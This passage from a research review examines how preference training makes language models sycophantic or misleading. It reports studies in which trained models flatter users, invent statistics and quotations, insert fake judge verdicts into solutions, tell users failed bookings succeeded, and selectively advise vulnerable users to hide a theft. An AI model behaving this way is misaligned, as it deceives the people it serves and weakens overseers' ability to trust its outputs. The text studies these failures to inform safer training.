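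In the live chats, the experimenters told the critical AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint of the same work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The 0.46 points therefore measure how much more people liked an AI that backed them than one that condemned them. A tactful adviser who raised the other person's side might have scored as well as the flattering AI. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild support.

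In a study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than those who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

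In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Ratings differed clearly in the policy discussions, where participants scored the objective version below the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust on five-point scales. In a separate test of factual questions where a user pushed for wrong answers, the objective version's final answers were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version.

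The strongly sycophantic version answered only 9 percent of the factual questions correctly under pressure, but participants rated it about the same as the ordinary model. In the previous section's toy example, the pull toward the unclear zone depended on how steeply approval rises. Here approval rose from the candid version to the ordinary one and then leveled off, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small further rise. If the same holds for other kinds of influence, stronger flattery would bring developers little extra approval.

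Participants may have given the objective version low marks because of how it disagreed with them, not because they disliked accuracy. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that its instructions also changed its tone, and they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. If tone was the problem, a developer could fix it by making the model more polite, but if participants disliked disagreement itself, approval and accuracy would really conflict.

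### What reward models add

A reward model can add biases of its own to those of its raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for biases involving length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of replies, and the majority's choice was compared with the scores of four reward models. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

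The reward models favored list formatting in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people liked lists too and disagreed with the models only about 15 percent of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50 percent of the time. Vagueness is the closest of the five features to borderline influence. A vague reply makes many broad claims that nobody can easily prove wrong, so a model that learns to write this way becomes harder to fault without becoming more helpful. In this test, however, the reward models favored vagueness and most people did not.

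On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Small imbalances in the training data may explain part of this difference. In a sample of 2,500 human choices from the data behind these reward models, annotators picked the reply with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when the other reply had none. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated reply loses, the models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

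People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models behaved much like them. Language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. The flattery was heavy-handed, such as praise for an insightful question, so people might respond differently to a subtler kind. Still, developers who replace human raters with AI judges risk rewarding flattery more than people would.

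*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar problem in a reward model trained on the choices of Gemma, a Google language model, which judged replies according to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted reward gave it a positive weight. The reward is a weighted sum of named features, so its developers could find that weight and prevent it from being positive. This is harder with a reward model that produces only a single score.

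The wording of a judge's instructions also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that lead an AI judge to favor sycophantic replies. They then trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasized these values. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than versions trained on rubrics that de-emphasized them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the effect depends on which values the rubric emphasizes rather than on the use of an AI judge.

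*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on factual questions where each model already scored the correct answer highest. When a user suggested a wrong answer, all five showed a significant bias toward agreeing, but the bias was much smaller in the four recent models than in the older one.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models also tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. This encourages a language model to drop hedges even when it is unsure. A rater who cannot check a claim has little way to tell when the confidence is unwarranted. The paper also cites evidence that length and sycophancy are entangled inside a reward model, so a language model trained to exploit one also shows more of the other. A developer who penalizes only flattery may therefore end up with a different bias. Some of the reward for length is deserved, though,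 because longer answers often contain more information.

### Which way selection pushes

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake or correcting it on a given question. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all 128. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on the 30 to 40 percent of prompts already mentioned, and slightly more often when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

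The team then sorted the prompts by whether this gap favored agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N selection to replies from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to agree on prompts where the gap favored agreement, and less likely to agree where it favored correction. They had measured the gaps on a different model's replies, so the reward model's tendencies carried over to a second model.

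On the other 60 to 70 percent of prompts, the same pressure makes a model more truthful. The total effect depends partly on where the model starts. If the best-scoring reply agreed with the user on 35 percent of prompts, very strong selection would bring any model toward that rate. A model that starts at 20 percent would become more sycophantic, and one that starts at 60 percent would become less so.

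This helps to explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies made a helpful-only version of Claude 1.3 less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes about poems. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. When the team picked the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic, sycophancy fell but remained at about 75 percent on the hardest misconceptions. An ideal reward model that always favored the truth would have reduced it to about 25 percent.

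The team also made a less sycophantic version of the same reward model by adding a request for truthful answers before each conversation. Selecting responses with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than selecting them with the original. The original reward model could therefore reduce sycophancy and still leave more of it than necessary, which a study would miss if it compared a language model only with its earlier version.

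### Sycophancy before preference training

Sycophancy appears in models before preference training, which is evidence that approval is not its main source. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) used prompts in which a user describes their background and opinions, then asks a question with two possible answers, one of which matches those opinions. Larger models chose the matching answer more often, including models with no preference training. Sycophancy did not rise steadily with more steps of reinforcement learning, and in the 22-billion-parameter models it fell slightly if anything. At the largest size, however, the model without preference training was less sycophantic than those with it.

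A model trained only to continue text can agree with the user even though its training didn't reward anyone's approval. Text that expresses one political opinion usually continues with others that fit it, so an accurate predictor will supply them.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test and two others on three open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. On the 2022 test, where 50 percent would be neutral, the base models already agreed with the user 71 to 72 percent of the time. This rose to 80 to 92 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and was 82 to 92 percent after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning also accounted for nearly all of the rise in the test of social flattery. In the third test, which measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under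 pressure, it made all three models less sycophantic.

Across the three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point. One of the models, OLMo 3, went on to match users' opinions more often after the stage that followed preference training, which rewards answers a program can check. The rate rose from 82 to 94 percent, the biggest rise in any stage after fine-tuning, and rater approval is unlikely to explain it.

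Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a different result with the same OLMo 3 model. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly and had the user object to each answer. The model gave in 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent afterwards. Yang and colleagues, who used mathematical and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful objections, saw a rise only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. Both teams found a slight fall for another model, Tülu 3. The size of the effect evidently depends a great deal on the questions and on how hard the user pushes.

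Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the way nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs were made. The developers took the preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, assuming that the larger model writes better answers. The larger model also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies lowered it to 0.6 percent. But the pairs contain almost no examples of the behavior. In the whole dataset, a user corrects a fact in only 11 conversations, and the model doesn't wrongly back down in any of them.

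OLMo 3 therefore became more sycophantic through preference training without anyone approving of sycophancy. The cause was neither rater error nor boundary-seeking, and inspecting individual preference pairs would not reveal it. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also provide limited evidence about human approval, because their preference data comes from AI judges and from rules such as preferring the larger model's answer. A small effect in these models does not rule out a larger one where developers train on thumbs-ups from users. A bias in human approval could instead enter earlier, during fine-tuning, if the example answers come from assistants that have already had preference training.

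### Mistaken raters or a vague standard

In the experiment with 266 misconceptions, raters who preferred the agreeing reply fairly clearly made a mistake by any standard that values truth, because every claim was false. But researchers cannot detect a vague standard by testing only false claims, because every question has a right answer.

The contested moral claims in the three preference datasets look more promising, since informed people disagree about them and raters favored validation in every dataset, but disagreement about a claim is different from disagreement about how a reply influences someone. A reply can support a contested view with fair reasons or with flattery, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale counts both as explicit validation. Sycophancy is also only part of borderline influence, since the assistant that praises a laptop and leaves out its battery life need not agree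 with anything the customer believes.

The advice experiments provide some evidence for both explanations. Participants described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many had not noticed its slant and were mistaken about what they were rating. The people who chose a sycophantic AI because it understood them may have recognized the slant and valued it. They might stand by that choice on reflection, or disagree among themselves about how much comfort an adviser should offer.

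After participants in the live chats had given their ratings, Cheng and colleagues told them that the experimenters had decided in advance whether the AI would take their side. The published results do not include any ratings made after participants learned this.

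## The experiments on making wrong answers convincing

Accepting a wrong answer as correct is always a mistake, and researchers can count how often it happens, whereas someone who prefers a flattering adviser may have misjudged the advice or may simply enjoy the flattery. Wen and colleagues counted these mistakes before and after preference training, on two tasks with known answers. After training, people approved of the models' work more often, though it was hardly more accurate. Other researchers often cite the study as evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead, but a later re-examination of its code found that much of the effect may come from an unusual set-up.

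The study uses the three quantities introduced earlier: true correctness, the rating a person gives, and the automatic proxy that training rewards. Models that exploit a proxy often produce work that no person would accept. For example, one summarization model learned to raise its word-overlap score by writing barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether tricks that work on the proxy also work on people. They called this outcome "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". In earlier experiments, researchers had told models to deceive or trained them on deceptive examples, but Wen and colleagues used what they described as a standard pipeline.

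### The tasks, the rewards and the raters

In the reading task, a model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage and argues for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and come from QuALITY, a dataset in which three to five people with no time limit determined each correct answer. For each question, the team kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on about 530 examples of answers with arguments.

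They then trained it against two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of about 8,500 similar arguments, which they assessed without a time limit. The general one was trained on about 38,700 Chatbot Arena comparisons on all kinds of prompts.

The programming task uses APPS, a set of difficult algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The team first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on the reference solutions. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they based a substitute on a pilot study in which raters typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The substitute rewarded a program whenever it passed the problem's two easiest tests, which most of the starting model's attempts passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's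 verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and people's verdicts.

The training signals were substitutes for human judgement, but people did the final rating. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The team had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The raters earned more for correct judgements, did not know which model they were judging and never saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that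 each answer was right on a five-step scale, and anything above 50 percent counted as approval.

Each comparison covered 250 questions, but the team computed the false positive rate from only the roughly 100 that both the starting model and the trained model had got wrong. In the reading task, each question had only one wrong option, so both models were defending the same wrong answer, and any difference in approval must come from the arguments.

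### How often people were fooled

| Training signal | Change in approval (points) | Share of ratings that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. People judging the model trained against the task-specific reward model did worse than random guessing. They also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, more of them expressed full confidence in wrong answers, while in programming their confidence mostly moved to 75 percent, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

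Because correctness barely changed, the changes in people's error and approval rates show which mistakes increased. The share of answers that were wrong but approved must have risen by half the sum of the two changes, and the share that were correct but rejected by half their difference. In programming, approved wrong programs account for nearly all of the 14-point rise in errors. With the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers account for about 11 points of the 16-point rise, and rejected correct answers account for the other 5. That run seems to have made some correct answers less convincing as well, which one would not expect if training had simply made the model more persuasive.

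Most raters did worse on the trained models (71 percent with the task-specific reward model, 76 percent with the general one and 90 percent in programming), so the result did not come from a few gullible raters. If training had made no difference, increases this large would occur by chance about 0.3 percent of the time in each reading run and 4.9 percent of the time in programming, which had only ten raters. Raters also did not try less hard with the trained models. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

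The raters had only three minutes, though, and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace, so they had to skim or search. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so their results cannot show how quickly the effect would shrink with better raters.

In an additional experiment, the researchers rewarded models for true correctness instead of the proxies and had people rate the answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxies. In the reading task, the arguments remained unconvincing because the training did not reward them, and people often chose "not sure". In programming, people's confidence matched the facts better than before. The models therefore became misleading when the reward depended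 on what a hurried person would accept, and reinforcement learning itself was not the cause.

### Which tactics worked

The raters wrote down their reasons, and the team used these comments to identify the tactics that had convinced them. Some of these tactics plainly break the rules of honest argument, while others would be acceptable in many settings.

Invented evidence is the clearest violation. Both the starting model and the trained model produced it, but the starting model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and people found the trained model's more convincing. In one example that Wen and colleagues classify as fabrication, the trained model's output used economic statistics to support the claim that cheaper access to research would increase publishers' funds. The rater agreed and gave the statistics as the reason. This is rater error, because anyone who knew the evidence was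 invented would reject it.

Cherry-picked quotations are closer to borderline influence, because advocates routinely quote the passages that help their side, and people disagree about how much contrary evidence they ought to mention. One question asked whether the rulers in a science fiction story were robots or aliens. Both models wrongly chose aliens and quoted pieces of the story, but only the trained model's selection convinced the raters. Even if the method was borderline, it led raters who were trying to find the correct answer to approve a wrong one.

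Two other changes would be improvements in other contexts. The trained model stuck to its answer, whereas the starting model sometimes argued for one option and then drifted into defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. The trained model also made fewer glaring logical errors, but some of its arguments contained a faulty step in otherwise sensible reasoning. When a model learns to write consistently, raters can no longer rely on contradictions as a warning sign, even if the model hasn't become more dishonest.

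In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27 percent of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58 percent, but the rater caught the mistake only in the starting model's program, which was clearly laid out and failed the first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were generally more tangled, with fewer helper functions (small named units that make code easier to follow). They also had fewer of the obvious errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

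Hard-to-read code is an even less certain violation than a selective quotation, since a programmer can write tangled code for honest reasons. The reward depended only on the results of two tests, so a tidy program and a tangled one with the same results would receive the same reward. Tangled code must therefore have spread as a side effect of something else, even though it made the raters' job harder. It does not count as boundary-seeking, which requires that reward be highest in the unclear zone.

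If raters make errors, training should make the faults they notice rarer while the ones they miss survive, and these observations fit that pattern. But apart from the measurements of code structure, the descriptions are based on examples, and nobody counted how often the models invented or cherry-picked evidence before and after training. Raters also judged only whether an answer was right, which leaves little room for a vague standard. A model could have moved toward borderline methods of arguing in ways this experiment couldn't detect.

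Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading model from its internal activations. They adapted a method that almost perfectly detects a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it encounters a trigger. On the misleading model, the method did little better than guessing. The activations may have contained no sign that the model was doing anything wrong, because it had learned only what tended to earn reward.

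### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the model in the reading experiment could do little except bluff. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also co-wrote the research on user feedback described earlier. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is when companies train models on paid raters' judgements.

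They first ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and got the same simulated result, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model already chose B for 88.5 percent of questions. A model that had learned to read the passages and argue about them would not do this, so they checked the code.

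The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages. It judged that the shortened passage lacked enough information to answer the question in 86 to 88 percent of cases. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, but it answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly when it had the full passage, so the estimate is probably close.

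The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without the passage. A real quotation and an equally polished invented one would therefore get the same score. An appendix to the original paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, which do not include the passage, but the main text never discusses the omission, and most readers would assume that the reward model could check the answer.

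According to the covariance formula in the theory section, training makes correct answers more common only if they tend to earn more reward than wrong ones. Without the passage, the reward model in this set-up had little basis for giving correct answers more reward, but it could still favor arguments that sounded confident and well supported. The set-up also forced the model being trained to choose an option, whereas an ordinary assistant could say that the text it had received was too short.

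In one of the original results, accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness, presumably with the same shortened passages. This suggests that the model could find some useful clues in the opening of the passage or the wording of the options. The original reward models gave it much less incentive to use them.

### Running the reading task with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, making several changes at once. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in 128,000. They asked the model to reason before answering, whereas the original had it answer first and then justify its choice. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions.

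In this version, accuracy rose from 49 percent to about 72 percent, whereas in the original it fell from about 52 to 50 percent. The reward rose along with accuracy, and the model's answers became fairly evenly divided between A and B.

Chandna and colleagues then tested how much of this came from the full text. They cut the text as before, again withheld the passage from the reward model, and kept the newer language model and the new instructions. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, which confirms that the model needed the full text to learn the task. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

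This second result complicates Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing text entirely explains why the original model gained reward without improving. Removing the text again should then have brought the pattern back, but it did not. The missing text may be necessary for the effect, but it was not sufficient. Either the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered, and they did not test these separately. They argue that the original finding is fragile in either case, since it depends on a particular older model or disappears after small changes in wording.

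The new instructions are a plausible cause, because they changed more than the wording. They describe a checker that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story exactly, and they tell the reward model to treat any other quotation as unreliable. Such a checker would make invented quotations less likely to be rewarded, even for a model that had been given only a tenth of the story. If the checker explains the result, that is encouraging for developers, because quotations are easy to check.

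The two teams also define failure differently. Chandna and colleagues looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues required only that approval rise while accuracy stayed flat. If reward rose in the run with shortened passages while accuracy stayed near chance, the model may still have become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

Most importantly, Chandna and colleagues did not have people rate the new models' answers. A model that is right 72 percent of the time still gets 28 percent wrong, and training could have made those wrong answers more convincing. Suppose people's false positive rate had risen as it did in the original run, from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. Before training, 51 percent of answers were wrong, so about 24 percent of all answers would have been wrong but accepted. After training, about 20 percent would have been. Users would see slightly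 fewer convincing mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

The re-examination gives good reason to doubt that ordinary preference training would leave accuracy unchanged on this task. It is much weaker evidence on whether people become worse at spotting the errors that remain. It also covers only one of the three original runs. The task-specific reward model had the same gap in its inputs, so that run probably has similar problems, but nobody has repeated it with the full text. Each run took eight powerful processors about three days, which limited how many variations a university group could try.

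### What the programming result still shows

The programming experiment has milder versions of these problems. Its code limited both the problem description and the model's answer to 384 tokens. This cut off about a third of the descriptions, and some reference solutions were longer than the limit. The model lost reward whenever its program was cut off, which created an incentive for dense code. The reward itself does not explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read, but this incentive may explain it.

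Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts to the problem descriptions explained most of the effect in that experiment. About two thirds of the descriptions were complete, and the reward tracked part of what makes a program correct. The programming result is therefore the more credible half of the original study, though it is based on ten raters and only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

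The result is also less surprising than it sounds. The team had observed that people check programs with a few simple tests, and rewarded the model for passing simple tests. Its programs then passed the simple tests people wrote. The experiment still shows that the training carries over to new tests from real people, who could read the code as well as run it. But the team built the reward by hand to imitate one checking habit. A reward model trained on programmers' actual judgements might also have rewarded clear code, which programmers like.

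### The reply on realism and intention

The original team told Chandna and colleagues that they had designed the reward models to be flawed in order to simulate flawed supervision, since people with little time cannot check a long article against every argument. They said they had not told the model to deceive anyone, given it deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behavior intentional, because nearly every practical reward can be exploited. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford the computing power to avoid this, even if the leading ones can.

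The reply is persuasive on the question of intention. The training data contained no request for invented statistics, and the people who rated the arguments could see the passage, unlike the reward model. An argument that impressed a judge without the text could easily have failed with a reader who had it. The experiments found that many such arguments also convinced readers who had the text, and the re-examination leaves that finding intact.

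The reply is weaker on realism. The team justified withholding the passage by pointing to earlier experiments in which human judges did not see it either. But Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help, such as an opponent who argued for the other answer or a tool that verified quotations. Without such help, a judge can consider little besides how an argument sounds. Some developers may well cut long inputs, but a company that trains a model to answer questions about documents would normally try to fix a fault that hides nine tenths of each document.

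The reply also calls the study a "model organism", a term for a system that researchers build to have a particular failure in order to study it. That description is reasonable, but the original paper presented its pipeline as standard and contrasted it with studies that used rewards designed to be exploited. The study is better evidence about a narrower situation, in which a model cannot know the answer, a judge cannot check it, and the model has to argue anyway. Real users ask such questions, for example about obscure facts or private events. In those cases training would reward bluffing unless raters gave credit for admitting ignorance.

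### Later tests with automated judges

In a later experiment, approval and accuracy diverged even though the model had everything it needed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was right, and the share of favorable votes was the reward. The problem and the visible solution were both complete, and the judge could solve about two thirds of such problems itself.

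Accuracy on new problems first rose to a peak of about 73 percent, compared with 77 percent for a model trained on true correctness. After the peak, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the decline came sooner. This kind of failure can therefore happen even when the judge isn't missing information, though a less capable judge makes it worse.

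The tactics were cruder than those in the reading task. The model inserted comments in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already ruled in its favor. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in almost all of them later on. The model also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Few human raters would fall for a fake verdict inside a solution, and they would probably mark the solution down. Wen and colleagues set out to test whether a model that learns to fool a proxy also fools people. Kenton and colleagues did not test this, because they used no human raters.

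They also tried having the judge compare two solutions, as preference training usually does, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's accuracy much steadier and raised peak accuracy to about 75 percent. But the critic needed a word limit, because it otherwise learned to win by writing at length. With the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solutions it was criticizing.

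In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered comparison of weak and thorough tests for training models to program. Three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on 250 beginner-level problems. In one version they earned reward for passing about three tests per problem, and in the other for passing about a hundred different ones. If training teaches models to exploit weak tests, a growing share of the programs that earn reward should be faulty.

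In the main model, programs that passed the weak tests but failed the thorough ones made up about 15 percent of rewarded programs at both the start and the end of training. About half of these were definitely wrong, and most of the rest failed because of faults in the thorough tests. On new problems, models trained on weak tests and models trained on thorough tests differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The models had also produced mostly the same wrong outputs before training. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ways to cheat, at least for models this small and within 400 training steps.

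The theory described earlier explains why the share stayed level. A correct program and a faulty one that passes the same tests earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. But this process can still raise the false positive rate as Wen and colleagues measured it, because they counted accepted programs as a share of wrong programs, not wrong programs as a share of accepted ones. An invented example makes the difference clear:

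| Per 100 programs | Correct | Wrong but pass simple tests | Fail simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| After training | 47 | 33 | 20 |

About 42 percent of the programs that pass simple tests are wrong, both before and after training. But the share of wrong programs that pass rises from 38 to 62 percent, only because the trained model writes far fewer programs that fail. A rater who relied on these tests alone would have a much higher false positive rate, even though the model had become more accurate and had not learned any new way to make wrong programs pass.

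In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model did not become noticeably more accurate, which is the troubling part. The same process could produce this result if the extra passes came mainly on problems the model had almost no chance of solving, where any program that passed the simple tests was wrong. Otherwise, the model must have learned to target simple tests or lost some of its ability in training, perhaps because a third of the problem descriptions were cut off.

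## Training on simulated users' approval

In most experiments on training for user approval, a language model plays the user, such as a customer, patient or voter, and its ratings become the reward. Williams and colleagues explain that collecting new ratings from real people after every round of training would be expensive, and that it could be unethical to let a chatbot practice manipulation on people who are struggling with drugs or gambling.

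A drawback of simulated users is that training maximizes one model's guess at what people approve of. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists bias, drifting behavior and sensitivity to prompt wording among the weaknesses of simulated users. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which checks simulated customers against real purchases, describes how such a weakness could distort training. If simulated customers resist sales pressure less than real ones do, training will reward pressure that real customers ignore or punish.

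### Chatbots that encourage bad decisions

Williams and colleagues built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

- In therapy talk, users describe a temptation such as gambling, theft or drugs, and like replies that support it.
- In booking assistance, users ask for a flight, a table or a hotel room, but the booking tool always fails, and they cannot see the error.
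- In action advice, users are undecided about something risky, such as trying cigarettes or skipping their medication.
- In political questions, the wording of a question gives away the user's views.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. In three of the settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In the action advice setting, GPT-4o-mini played the user because the smaller model was not realistic enough. After each round of conversations, the team treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained on both with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which learns from single replies marked good or bad and does not need pairs. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

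The starting model behaved acceptably in almost all conversations, except for some of those about action advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In action advice, the model left out the risks, and many more users went ahead with the action. On political questions, the model had often agreed with users from the start, and it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

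In booking assistance, the model learned to avoid admitting the error by telling users that the booking had gone through, questioning whether they should make the trip at all, or continuing to ask for details as if there had been no error.

The simulation rewarded these replies. In action advice, for example, users who took the risk had a good time and rated later replies more highly, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Training also found the harmful replies easily, which is more informative. It did so even though the model's safety training discouraged most of what the users liked. Because the method explores only by sampling what the model already tends to write, the model must have been producing faint versions of the harmful advice from the start. The same behavior emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

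Most of these cases reflect rater error. The booking customers were missing a fact, and the gambler approved of the advice because she wanted permission. Few informed people would consider instructions for hiding a theft to be borderline.

### Singling out a few users

Because real users of a therapy chatbot would not all reward encouragement to steal, Williams and colleagues split the simulated therapy users into two groups. The chatbot's stored notes described the first group as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful support. The second group, described as independent, preferred appropriate advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly.

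In the idealized solution from the theory section, if the prompt reveals which group a user belongs to, the ratings of the other 98 percent of users don't affect the replies that user gets. This explains why a large group's ratings do so little to protect a small group. In a real network, those ratings might still have protected the minority, but they did not when the minority was 2 percent of users.

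The notes' descriptions of users arguably made it obvious whom to exploit. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both groups, the team replaced them with a hint about each user's favorite color, which was red for users who rewarded harmful support and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. In this setup, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

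The experiment can work even if most people dislike bad advice, as long as a few reward it reliably enough to affect training and the model has some clue to who they are. Simulated users, who follow instructions, are probably more consistent than a real minority would be. Paid annotators are harder to single out, because the model normally has no information about the person who will rate its response.

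Targeted behavior is also hard to detect. The trained models scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with users of whom 2 percent were vulnerable showed no difference. When the team asked a trained model to reason privately before replying, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### What the safeguards changed

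The team first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. The model remained harmful in therapy conversations even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. But its benchmark scores improved, so a developer who relied on them might have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general question about harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting.

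In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations. The model still became harmful, although it trained only on conversations that had passed the filter, which Williams and colleagues describe as borderline cases. This differs from a drift toward borderline persuasion, which would have left the model giving unclear replies, the kind that still earned reward.

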